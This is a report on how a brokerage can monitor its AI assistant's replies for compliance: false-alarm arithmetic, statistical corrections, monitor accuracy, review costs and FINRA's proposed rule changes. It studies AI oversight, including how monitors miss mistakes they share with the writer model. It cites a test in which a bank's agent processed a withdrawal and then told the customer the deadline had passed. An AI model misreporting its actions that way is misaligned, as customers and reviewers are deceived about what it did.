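| Violation rate | Violations flagged | Compliant conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A vendor can truthfully report that nearly all of a monitor's flags were correct in a test where a third of the conversations were violations. Nearly all of its flags may still be wrong at a brokerage where violations are much rarer. The share of correct flags will also fall as the brokerage improves its AI and violations become less common, even if the monitor stays the same.

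Flags that are right 8 per cent of the time are still useful. A reviewer would find a violation in about one in 12 flagged conversations, compared with one in 1,000 conversations chosen at random. To make the flags more reliable, the firm should work on specificity first. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent would bring the share of correct flags to 47 per cent, whereas raising sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent would bring it only to 9 per cent.

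"False positive rate" can mean either the share of compliant conversations that the monitor flags, which is 1 per cent in this example, or the share of flags that are wrong, which is 92 per cent. A firm comparing two products should check which figure each vendor quotes.

There appears to be no published, measured false-alarm rate for the software that financial firms use to monitor employees' emails and chats. The nearest figures are for software that looks for money laundering in payments. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats a common claim that often more than 95 per cent of alerts from rule-based systems are false. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), simple rules caught 78 per cent of the suspicious cases, and 18 per cent of their alerts were correct. Because payments and conversations differ, these figures show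 only that large numbers of false alarms are a familiar problem in compliance.

Missed violations are harder to notice. FINRA has found that firms' reviews of electronic messages are often too shallow and may miss text in languages other than English, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

### Correcting the count

If the brokerage reported the share of conversations its monitor flagged as its violation rate, the figure would be 1.09 per cent instead of 0.1. It can correct this if it knows how often the monitor is wrong. The flagged conversations are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

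flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the brokerage's numbers, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

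To estimate the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, the brokerage has to have reviewers label a random sample of conversations and compare their labels with the monitor's. The reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's labels first, since those could influence their own. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about one violation, too few to estimate sensitivity, so the brokerage would also need a collection of known violations.

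Specificity causes more trouble in the formula, because the correction subtracts one small number from another that is almost the same size. Here the flagged rate is 1.089 per cent and the monitor's false alarms account for almost all of it. If the brokerage's estimate of specificity is slightly wrong, the answer changes completely:

| Estimated specificity | Corrected violation rate | Implied violations in one million conversations |
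|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.66% | about 6,600 |
| 99.1% | 0.21% | about 2,100 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 98.9% | −0.01% | impossible |
| 98.5% | −0.46% | impossible |

Errors of this size are normal. If people label 1,000 compliant conversations, the monitor should have wrongly flagged about ten, but by chance the number could easily be between four and 17. The estimated specificity would then be between 98.3 and 99.6 per cent.

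Researchers have run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled items for each of two test conditions, and the corrected difference between the conditions could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

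When violations are very rare, the firm would learn more by ignoring the monitor and counting the violations that people find in a random sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even if sensitivity and specificity are both 99 per cent, the correction is more precise than a count based on the same number of human labels only when the violation rate is above about 1 per cent (and below 99). For the brokerage's monitor, the threshold is about 1.4 per cent. To estimate its rate of 0.1 per cent to within 0.05 percentage points, the brokerage would need people to read about 15,000 conversations for a simple count, and more than 150,000 for the correction.

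The firm may also have to measure the monitor's error rates again whenever it changes the AI that writes the replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one AI judge to mark biology answers from two models. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A value of 0 means the judge does no better than chance. In one comparison, reusing error rates measured on one model led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

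### Combining machine and human labels

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the count that people make and uses the monitor to adjust it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a formula, which in this case amounts to:

estimated rate = rate found by people + *λ* × (share flagged in the other conversations − share flagged in the sample)

The last term corrects for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few violations. If people read 10,000 random conversations and find ten violations, the sample's rate is 0.10 per cent. If the monitor flags 1.20 per cent of those conversations but only 1.09 per cent of the rest, the sample probably has a slightly higher rate of violations than the other conversations. *λ* is the weight given to the monitor. With *λ* at 0.08, the estimate falls to 0.091 per cent.

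For any fixed *λ*, this estimate is right on average even if the monitor is badly biased, because the same bias affects both flagged shares and cancels out. But the conversations that people labelled must be a random sample from the same period. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the violation rate has changed since the sample was taken, as it might in a market crash. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works then, provided the monitor's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

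Combining human labels with machine judgments can help a lot when the outcome is common and the machine is fairly accurate. Divekar (2026) combined 30 human labels with a language model's judgments of search results in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved alone.

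The brokerage would gain far less. With a violation rate of 0.1 per cent and a monitor whose flags are right 8 per cent of the time, the best choice of *λ* makes 10,000 human labels about as informative as 10,800 without the monitor. If specificity were 99.99 per cent, they would be as informative as more than 50,000. Machine labels therefore save little human reading unless false alarms are about as rare as violations.

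### How well do monitors agree with experts?

The most relevant test is by Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*. They derived 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, generated customer questions and AI replies, and had three financial experts label 1,020 pairs. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines the share of violations it flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

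| Monitor | F1 on replies, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| FinGuard, a small model trained on these rules | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, strict setting | 73 |
| GPT-5.1, given the list of violations | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, given the same list | 53 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 19 |

A small model trained for the task did much better than far larger general ones, although newer general models have since come out. The gap between the two Qwen3Guard settings shows how much the results depend on what a firm counts as a violation.

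Even the best score would mean many false alarms in live use, where violations are probably much rarer than in the test, in which they made up 31 per cent of replies. Dou and colleagues don't separately report FinGuard's sensitivity, the share of violations it caught. If it equalled the share of flags that were right, FinGuard wrongly flagged about 6.5 per cent of compliant replies. At that rate, a monitor checking one million conversations, 1,000 of them violations, would raise about 65,000 false alarms, and only about 1.3 per cent of its flags would be right.

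Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to institutions' own policies without human-labelled examples, then tested it on 100 new questions, all of them violations. Its F1 score rose from 68 to 94, which means it caught 52 of the violations before the change and 88 after it. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 on this test, so the scores don't show whether FinGuard also began to flag more compliant questions.

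The experts agreed on 86.9 per cent of labels at first. They revised 108 labels after discussion and dropped 30 pairs they still disagreed on, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. In almost 3 per cent of pairs, a harmless question got a noncompliant reply, which a monitor that checked only the customers' questions would miss.

Other financial tests are less informative. *EADC* (2026) found that an AI judge gave answers to compliance questions only slightly higher scores on average than human experts did. But the comparison covered 36 answers, and a small average difference can hide large errors in opposite directions. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 from a check of AI judges by three finance professionals, but it also describes these figures as the average agreement between pairs of experts, so they may show how well the experts agreed with each other.

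Medical researchers have compared automated graders with experts more carefully. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 94.5 per cent of 1,296 judgments (kappa 0.86). Individual physicians matched a verdict based on the other two physicians' judgments 92.3 per cent of the time (kappa 0.81). Physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, and where experts disagree, a high score is weaker evidence that the grader is right. Judging whether an answer about a fund is "fair and balanced" is probably more like judging how evidence was applied than checking for a missing fact.

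An AI judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight language models on five clinical tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on 91 per cent of scores in one task, slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. In another task, it agreed with them on no more than 30 per cent. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the judges' verdicts helped only a little. A brokerage should therefore measure its monitor separately for each rule, because a monitor that is excellent at spotting forecasts may be poor at spotting missing risks.

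A monitor's verdict also depends on the information it is given. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for market manipulation in simulated trading. When the researchers removed trader names that hinted at the traders' roles, the monitors' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. In a related test, Claude Fable was more likely to accept orders that broke the rules when it was shown the trader's reasons, though telling it to check each rule explicitly reduced the problem. A compliance monitor could likewise be more lenient if the firm shows it the AI's explanation for a reply.

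### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

The cheapest way to build a monitor is to use the model that already writes the replies, with different instructions. If that model has learned incorrectly that a Medicare plan will add any medicine a doctor requests, it may tell customers so and then miss the error when monitoring. It would still catch careless slips, such as a missing risk warning, but it would be weakest at catching errors in what it has learned, which are also the most likely to recur in thousands of conversations.

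Using a different model helps less than it might seem to, because models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims, and both accepted 13.3 per cent of the false ones. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. If two monitors each missed 10 per cent of violations and their misses were independent, ten in 1,000 violations would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about 33 would.

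Research conflicts on whether a firm should buy its monitor from a different company than the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same underlying design. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes mainly from models answering multiple-choice questions, and the second from models judging which of two answers is better. Judging answers is closer to monitoring, so using a different vendor is probably a weak safeguard.

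More capable or specialised models may not solve the problem either. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two models built for grading tended to make mistakes on the same items as general language models. Some of that overlap may come from items on which the human graders also disagreed.

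A more promising approach is to give the monitor information that the writer didn't have or didn't use. Ordinary software can compare every fee in a reply with the firm's database, and it won't make the same factual errors as a language model. For claims that software can't look up, the firm can give the monitor the relevant page of the fund's documents and have it check whether the page supports the claim. People still need to read some of the conversations that every monitor passed, because agreement between monitors can't reveal a mistake they all make.

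FINRA allows firms to use AI in supervision if they have "vetted, tested and monitored" the tools (*Regulatory Notice 26-14*, 2026). FINRA sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity for these tools, and its suggestions for testing include no pass mark.

### Regulators' own monitors

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has described its system in the most detail. Software collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, and AI models pick out those relevant to a topic or that may break a rule. Experts then decide what to do. ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* explains that the work is divided this way because there are too many advertisements for people to read, and AI can't make the careful judgments that regulation requires.

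The system processed 59.6 million advertisements in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. Yet advertisers amended or removed 22,383 of them, down from 33,903 the year before. The fall could mean that advertisers were behaving better, or that the ASA was looking at different subjects. Decision Marketing's *ASA AI tool kept tabs on 28m online ads in 12 months* reports that the system found 94 per cent of the 2024 cases. The system also led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, 23 per cent of those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*.

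One of the ASA's projects shows how rare violations can be. After ruling against airlines in 2023 for misleading environmental claims, the ASA monitored about 140,000 advertisements and found five that clearly broke the rules. That is about one in 28,000, but it includes only violations that the system flagged for the experts. The ASA doesn't say what share of violations the system catches. If it caught half, the true number would be about ten.

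The US FDA announced in September 2025 that it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* notes that the agency gave no further details of the technology. The same announcement listed chatbot interactions among the kinds of promotion the FDA planned to oversee.

Turow writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that officials at the 2026 conference acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled and warning letters about promotional material, although the FDA had said publicly that it wasn't using AI for enforcement. One official warned that AI doesn't weigh the quality of scientific evidence and can give different answers to the same question. Another said that AI brings its own biases, as human reviewers do.

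Drug companies have started to run their material through AI before filing it, partly to see what the FDA's tools might flag. This could catch many errors early. But if companies and the agency use similar models, both may miss the same misleading claim, and the FDA's review would be less independent than it appears.

Financial regulators seem to be at an earlier stage. FINRA wrote in its July 2026 notice that it was exploring AI to make its reviews of firms' communications more efficient. Nine months earlier, in *Advancing FINRA’s Mission With AI*, its chief executive, Cook, listed existing tools that summarise investors' complaints and comments on proposed rules, and others that watch for market manipulation, but none that reviews advertising. Britain's FCA plans to use generative AI to review documents and support supervision in 2026/27, while people continue to make the decisions, according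 to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.

Regulators' automated monitors mostly read material that is public or that firms have filed. A conversation between a customer and a brokerage's AI is neither public nor filed, so a monitor can read it only if the firm hands over the transcript or the regulator poses as a customer.

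## What does each method cover, and at what cost?

A brokerage that can't approve its AI's replies in advance can still check them in other ways, but each way leaves something out.

| Method | Share of live conversations covered | Violations it catches best | Prevents harm or finds it? | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | None, except for stored text | Misleading claims and omissions in a finished text | Prevents | Qualified reviewers' time for each text | Fair on what it lets through, none on what it stops |
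| Sampling audit | The share people read, often under 1% | Common faults of any kind that a reader can recognise | Finds | Reviewers' time | Strong on the statistics, weak on reviewers' accuracy |
| Testing before release | None, since the customers are simulated | Repeatable faults on foreseeable questions | Prevents | Writing and scoring tests, again after each change | Fair on benchmarks, weak on real customers |
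| Constrained generation | All those within the limits | Unapproved wording, missing standard warnings | Prevents | Writing approved answers, and less helpful replies | Strong on form, weak on meaning |
| Automated monitor | Nearly all | Explicit breaches of rules it has learned or been given | Prevents if it blocks replies, otherwise finds | People's time reading false alarms | Fair in tests, weak in live regulated use |

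No published field study appears to have compared these methods on the same live conversations at a regulated firm, so the last column relies on separate evidence for each method. Monitors have been studied the most, but much of that research uses artificial conversations. For example, *CompliBench* (2026) tests AI judges of contact-centre compliance on dialogues that software generated from the centres' guidelines.

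A violation can also look compliant. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an AI assistant for financial advisers. When asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals, one version gave the amount, then speculated that the client was losing confidence in the market and suggested monitoring their emotional state. The reply passed a keyword check because it didn't promise returns or recommend shares. It still broke the rules, because nothing supported the remark about the client's confidence.

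Even a careful reader of the transcript can miss a false statement about what the AI did. In tests reported in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), customers asked a bank's AI agent to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline. In some cases the agent processed the withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. To catch this, a reviewer or monitor also needs the log of the agent's actions.

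Reading every conversation can still produce inconsistent verdicts. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives an example in which an AI reviewer reached opposite verdicts on two calls that were identical except for the agent's name.

### Combining the methods

A firm can use all five methods, each where it works best. A brokerage with one million conversations a month might do the following:

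1. A principal approves the stored answers and risk warnings that many customers will read word for word.
2. An independent team tests the system before release and after each change.
3. A fast monitor checks each reply and blocks the most likely violations.
4. A second monitor reads every finished conversation, and people read the ones it flags.
5. People also read a random sample of the conversations.

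Gupta (2026), a model-risk practitioner, recommends a similar combination in a response to FINRA titled *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*. Human review would depend on how serious a mistake could be. Replies about complex products or performance would go to a person, and the firm would sample the rest.

If 1,000 conversations still contain violations after the first three steps, a monitor with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity will flag 10,890 conversations. Reading them at ten minutes each takes about 1,815 hours. A random sample of 2,995 takes about 500 more. The total is roughly 1.4 per cent of the time needed to read everything, and it depends heavily on specificity:

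| Monitor's specificity | Conversations flagged | Hours reading flags | Total hours with the sample | Share of reading everything | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30,870 | 5,145 | about 5,640 | 3.4% | 35 |
| 99% | 10,890 | 1,815 | about 2,310 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 1,899 | 317 | about 820 | 0.5% | 5 |

A specificity of 99 per cent may be hard to reach. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor designed to review large volumes of conversations. When allowed to flag up to 5 per cent of safe replies, the monitor caught 93.2 per cent of harmful ones, and the next best model caught 65.7 per cent. At the brokerage, the same rates would produce nearly 51,000 flags and 8,500 hours of reading. A stricter threshold would cut the reading but miss more violations. The monitor also looks for general harms such as fraud, so a brokerage would have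 to train or test it on financial rules first.

The firm should also check whether a vendor's specificity applies to one rule or to the whole conversation. If a monitor checks 20 rules and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant conversations on each, it will flag about 18 per cent of compliant conversations overall, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, it would need a specificity of about 99.95 per cent on each rule.

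### What the combination still misses

The monitor still passes 100 conversations with violations, and the random sample has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. If the sample contained no violations among the conversations the monitor passed, the firm could say only that fewer than about 1,000 conversations with violations probably remained. The sample is useful mainly for checking the monitor and is a poor way to find individual victims.

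Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise four out of five of the 900 flagged violations, they will confirm 720 and dismiss 180. Together with the 100 that the monitor missed, that leaves 280 misled customers the firm does not know about. The firm finds out about the other 720 only after those customers have read the bad reply.

Choosing the sample by risk might help. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws samples weighted by risk. The share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples chosen only by how many people had seen the content. The brokerage would probably gain less, because it would be looking for violations that its monitor had already scored as low-risk. It could avoid this problem by using a different risk score,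 based for example on complaints or on large transfers by customers soon after a conversation.

### People and computers

Reviewers' pay is likely to be the largest running cost. At an assumed $50 an hour, including overheads, the brokerage would spend about $116,000 a month on the combined design with 99 per cent specificity, compared with about $8.3 million a month to read everything.

The ten minutes per conversation is also an assumption, but it is close to one company's experience. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce estimate that a person needs six to eight minutes to rate a five-minute call. Three people rating 100 calls would need about 35 hours in total, while the AI would cost a few dollars. Their raters judged qualities such as clarity and pronunciation, so a compliance reviewer who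 has to look up a fund's documents would probably be slower.

Automated checks can cost much less than human review. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) asked AI models questions about customer calls, such as whether the agent had verified the caller's identity. The eight models they priced cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per 1,000 requests in November 2026. If each request covers one rule, checking one million conversations a month against 20 rules would cost between $1,800 and $34,600 a month, or more if the conversations were unusually long.

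The more expensive models were not more accurate. On yes-or-no questions about service quality and required steps, the priced models were right about 83 to 88 per cent of the time, and the most expensive did slightly worse than the cheapest. None looks accurate enough for a person to review every flag it raises. If a model wrongly flagged 13 per cent of compliant conversations, reviewers would spend about 21,600 hours a month on false alarms, at a cost of more than $1 million.

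Laskar and colleagues at the contact-centre company Dialpad suggest accepting a model's confident answers and sending the rest to a stronger model. On the same questions, three models were right on 91 to 96 per cent of the answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent. This lowers the computing bill, but the firm would still have to check how many of the confident answers were false alarms.

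Checking replies before customers see them usually takes more computing, because the monitor may have to reread the conversation each time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that the computing needed for rereading grows with the square of a conversation's length. With ten questions and ten replies of similar length, the monitor reads 110 messages in total instead of 20. With twice as many, it reads 420 instead of 40.

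According to *PGuard* (2026), adding a second large model as a check can multiply the cost of running an assistant by 2.7. A check built into the assistant's own model added only 3.6 per cent for text, though it may share that model's mistakes.

Speed can also reduce coverage. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a live system that aims to finish nine out of ten checks in under 100 milliseconds, excluding network delays. It rejects messages that are too long to check, which make up 2.1 per cent of its traffic. A brokerage with the same rule and similar traffic would reject 21,000 of every million messages, perhaps including many from customers with complicated problems. Letting those messages through unchecked would avoid turning customers away but leave a gap in the monitoring.

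### Evidence from live use

The nearest field evidence on cost comes from Pinterest, which has used AI for over a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labels cost about 95 per cent less than human ones and arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks. Pinterest can therefore make these estimates daily, rather than monthly or quarterly as it did with human review. People still label a random part of the sample to check the AI.

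Pinterest reported these figures itself, and its task is easier than a brokerage's in some ways. It wants an overall rate, so it doesn't need a person to confirm every flag or contact everyone affected. A brokerage that does both won't cut its total costs by 95 per cent. Deciding whether a reply about a fund omits an important risk may also take more knowledge than deciding whether a post breaks Pinterest's rules.

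*ComplianceNLP* (2026) comes closer to comparing methods, although it deals with regulatory documents. A financial institution ran an AI system alongside its existing manual process for four months. In a separate test, 12 analysts processed 96 regulatory updates both with and without the system, and their average time fell from 47 minutes to 12. The analysts knew when they were using the system, which may have affected how they worked. A brokerage could apply the side-by-side design to conversations by having ordinary reviewers and a monitor check the same transcripts separately, then counting what each missed.

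### How quickly does the firm find a fault?

A fault that affects 1,000 conversations a month will reach about 233 customers if the firm finds it after a week, but one or two if the firm finds it within an hour. If the AI gave 50,000 people a month wrong information about their medicines, it would misinform about 70 in the first hour and 11,700 in the first week.

A monitor that runs every hour can still take days to reveal a fault. The brokerage's monitor normally flags about 363 conversations a day, nearly all of them by mistake. A new fault that affects 1,000 conversations a month would add about 30 flags a day. Since the normal count varies by about 19 from day to day by chance, one day's increase could easily pass unnoticed. Over a week, the extra 210 flags would stand out.

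Reading the flags promptly would reveal the fault faster. The fault would double the number of violations reviewers confirm each day, normally about 30, and many of the new cases would contain the same wrong statement, so the brokerage would probably notice within a day or two. If the reviewers had a two-week backlog, more than 460 customers would have received the wrong answer before anyone read the first case.

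If the monitor can't recognise the fault, the firm has to rely on its random sample or on complaints. Spread over a month, the sample covers about 100 conversations a day. It would take ten days on average to include an affected conversation, and by then the fault would have reached about 330 customers. One time in 20, it would take a month or longer.

A sudden rise in flags can also be a false alarm, for example if the vendor has updated the monitor. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, the AI labels the same items again, and experts check the ones that affected the result most. A brokerage could do the same while staff handle the topic, so that customers don't receive more bad answers during the investigation.

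### Correcting the fault

The firm first has to stop the AI from repeating the mistake. It can go back to the last version that passed its tests, if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise, it can show stored answers to customers who ask about the affected topic or pass them to staff. Someone with the authority to do this needs to be on duty at all hours. If a fault takes an hour to find but a manager takes a day to approve the shutdown, the fault will reach about 35 customers instead of one or two.

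The firm next needs to find everyone who received the wrong answer. Its monitor can search old transcripts for the claim rather than for an exact sentence, because the AI may have worded it differently each time. The firm can set a low threshold so that the search misses as few cases as possible, since an extra false alarm takes ten minutes to read and a missed case leaves a customer misinformed. The search should start from the day the faulty version went live, which may be well before the first complaint.

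The firm then needs to send affected customers a correction that names the mistake. If the AI said that the income fund had never lost money, the firm should tell them that the fund fell by 18 per cent in its worst year and explain how they can change their investment. All 233 people receive the same fixed text, so a principal can approve it in the ordinary way. The firm may be unable to reach people who used the chat without logging in, but it can put a notice where they would have found the assistant.

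The amount the firm owes each customer depends on what the customer did after the conversation. One may have bought the fund and lost money, another may have kept an investment they would otherwise have sold, and a third may have done nothing. The firm has to compare each customer's position with the one they would probably be in if the answer had been right. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812 for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. Paying 233 customers that amount would cost about C$189,000, and investment losses could be far larger. FINRA acknowledges that firms may face remediation costs when a communication turns out to be noncompliant, but it doesn't estimate them.

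Before restoring the normal service, the firm should add the fault to its tests and run them again. It also needs a fresh sample from that topic.

### Keeping the records

To do any of this, the firm needs a record of each conversation that includes the transcript, the time, the customer's identity if known, the versions of the model and instructions, the documents the AI used, and any actions it took. If the firm keeps only the transcript, it may know what the AI told a customer but not why, or which other customers used the same version.

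Record-keeping costs vary enormously between firms. *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) presents small, informal surveys by SIFMA, the main US securities trade association. Brokerages reported spending between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage. Staff time on record-keeping, excluding supervision, ranged from 2,000 hours a year at smaller firms to 42,320 at a large one. SIFMA collected these figures to argue for looser rules, and they cover all communications, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

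One of the letter's totals is wrong. The letter says large firms keep 28 million communications on a typical weekday and more than 1 trillion a year, but 28 million a weekday comes to only about 7 billion a year.

Storing chats with an AI would add little to what a large firm already keeps. One million conversations a month, with 20 messages each, would total 240 million messages a year, about as many as a large firm already stores in nine weekdays. A small firm would notice the increase more. Connecting records from different systems is probably harder than storing them, since firms told SIFMA they used between three and more than 50 vendors to capture employees' messages.

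Failing to keep records can be expensive too. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* reports more than 90 SEC cases over "off-channel" messages, which employees send through apps that their firms don't record. The penalties totaled more than $2.2 billion, or about $24 million per case.

SIFMA wants the SEC to require firms to keep only communications to or from registered persons, which it says would reduce the volume by 15 to 45 per cent. Read literally, the proposal would exclude a customer's chat with an AI, because an AI isn't a registered person. A firm that stopped keeping those chats would save some money on storage but could no longer sample them or use them to find the people it had misled.

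Keeping a message also doesn't mean anyone has checked it. In a comment on FINRA's July 2026 proposals, Collins notes this difference and asks whether a documented sampling method would be enough for large volumes of AI-generated content. The proposals don't settle this, so a firm can't yet be sure that checking a sample of 2,995 conversations a month would satisfy an examiner.

### Small firms

Below about 3,000 conversations a month, reading every conversation takes no longer than reading the brokerage's sample. A firm with 600 conversations a month could read them all in 100 hours, less than one full-time job. Its reviewers would still find violations only after they happened, but they wouldn't need a monitor to flag conversations for review.

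Sampling saves a small firm little reading. A firm with 2,000 conversations a month, two of which are violations, would have to read about 1,550 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, so it may as well read them all.

Testing and monitoring also have fixed costs. A set of 500 test cases takes as long to write for a firm with 600 conversations as for one with a million. A small firm may see only a handful of violations a year, too few to measure a monitor's sensitivity. It could buy tests and monitoring from a vendor and share the cost with other customers, but the vendor's tests won't cover the firm's own funds and fees, and if the vendor's monitor has a fault, many firms will have it at once.

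FINRA expects costs to follow a similar pattern if it lets firms choose which communications a principal must approve in advance. Firms would pay first to write new procedures, then for training, documentation and surveillance. Firms with many communications would probably pay less for each one, and those that already use risk-based review for other communications would have less to set up. Small firms might struggle with the initial work, although FINRA thinks they could save the most afterwards. FINRA gives no dollar figures and has asked firms to supply them.

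Under FINRA's proposal, a small firm could also keep approving everything, but its AI assistant could then give only stored answers. If a principal spent half an hour on each of 200 answers, the first approval would take 100 hours. After that, the principal would review only changes and answers to new questions. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait for a person, which a firm with 20 conversations a day can probably manage.

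## Should regulators stop requiring advance approval?

In July 2026, FINRA proposed ending the rule that a principal must approve every retail communication before use (Regulatory Notice 26-14). Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding, based on risk, which kinds of communication need approval.

FINRA argues that the current requirement fits AI badly. Firms struggle to tell which rule applies to an AI's message, because that depends on how many people receive it and whether it promotes anything. The speed and volume of AI writing make this harder. Commenters also told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval makes little sense when firms use AI extensively to review communications.

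Ending advance approval would have a limited effect on live conversations. A reply composed for one customer is probably correspondence, which a principal doesn't currently have to approve in advance. The change would mainly affect stored answers, and claims that an AI repeats to more than 25 customers in slightly different words.

### What firms would have to do

FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and firms may add their own. The examples show how each might apply to a brokerage's AI assistant.

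| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| How complex the product is, and how well the firm knows it | A customer asks about a structured product instead of a savings account |
| The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication | The firm considers who tests and supervises the AI |
| Whether it recommends or promotes anything | The AI explains retirement accounts, then suggests opening one |
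| Whether an affiliate or another company offers the product | The AI mentions a fund run by the brokerage's parent company |
| Whether it seems tailored to an audience or a person | The reply refers to the customer's inheritance |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | The reply quotes a five-year return |
| The medium and how the firm distributes it | The customer hears the answer on a call and can't reread it |
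| Past problems with similar products, services or methods | Reviewers have already found wrong answers about fees |

FINRA doesn't weight the factors or say how many should trigger approval. Some could count either for or against requiring it. For example, a tailored reply reaches only one person, which limits the harm, but it may also be more persuasive than a general advertisement.

A firm that let some retail communications go out unreviewed would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. It would also have to keep evidence that it had followed the procedures and show it to FINRA on request. These duties resemble the existing ones for institutional communications. FINRA still doesn't explain what would replace training when software does the writing.

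FINRA would also stop treating interactive social media posts differently from static ones. The distinction has become hard to apply because a post that only its author can change may still be open to comments from anyone. FINRA points out that a paid influencer with no qualifications is a risk in either kind of post.

### What would stay the same

Firms would remain responsible for everything they send, and their communications would still have to be fair, balanced and not misleading. Their procedures would still have to provide for a principal to review research reports for retail investors before use. A firm could keep approving everything in advance if it found that cheaper or better suited to its business.

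However, FINRA would remove some specific disclosure requirements and rely on its general standards instead. Retail communications that recommend a security would no longer have to disclose certain facts, such as whether the author has a financial interest in it. Holland & Knight (2026) describes this change as an attempt to bring the rules for brokers closer to those for investment advisers. It could make automated monitoring harder, because software can easily check for a required disclosure, but deciding whether a communication is "fair and balanced" takes judgment.

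FINRA also intends to keep the rule that a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it. Firms must file advertisements for particular mutual funds within 10 business days of first use, so a principal would still have to approve them within that time, even if customers had already seen them.

If an AI assistant tells 3,000 customers in varying words that the income fund is among the cheapest, and FINRA treats those messages as one retail communication, the firm may have to file it and get a principal to approve it, even though there is no single text to file. Under the proposal, how a message is classified would matter less for supervision, but the same uncertainty would remain for filing.

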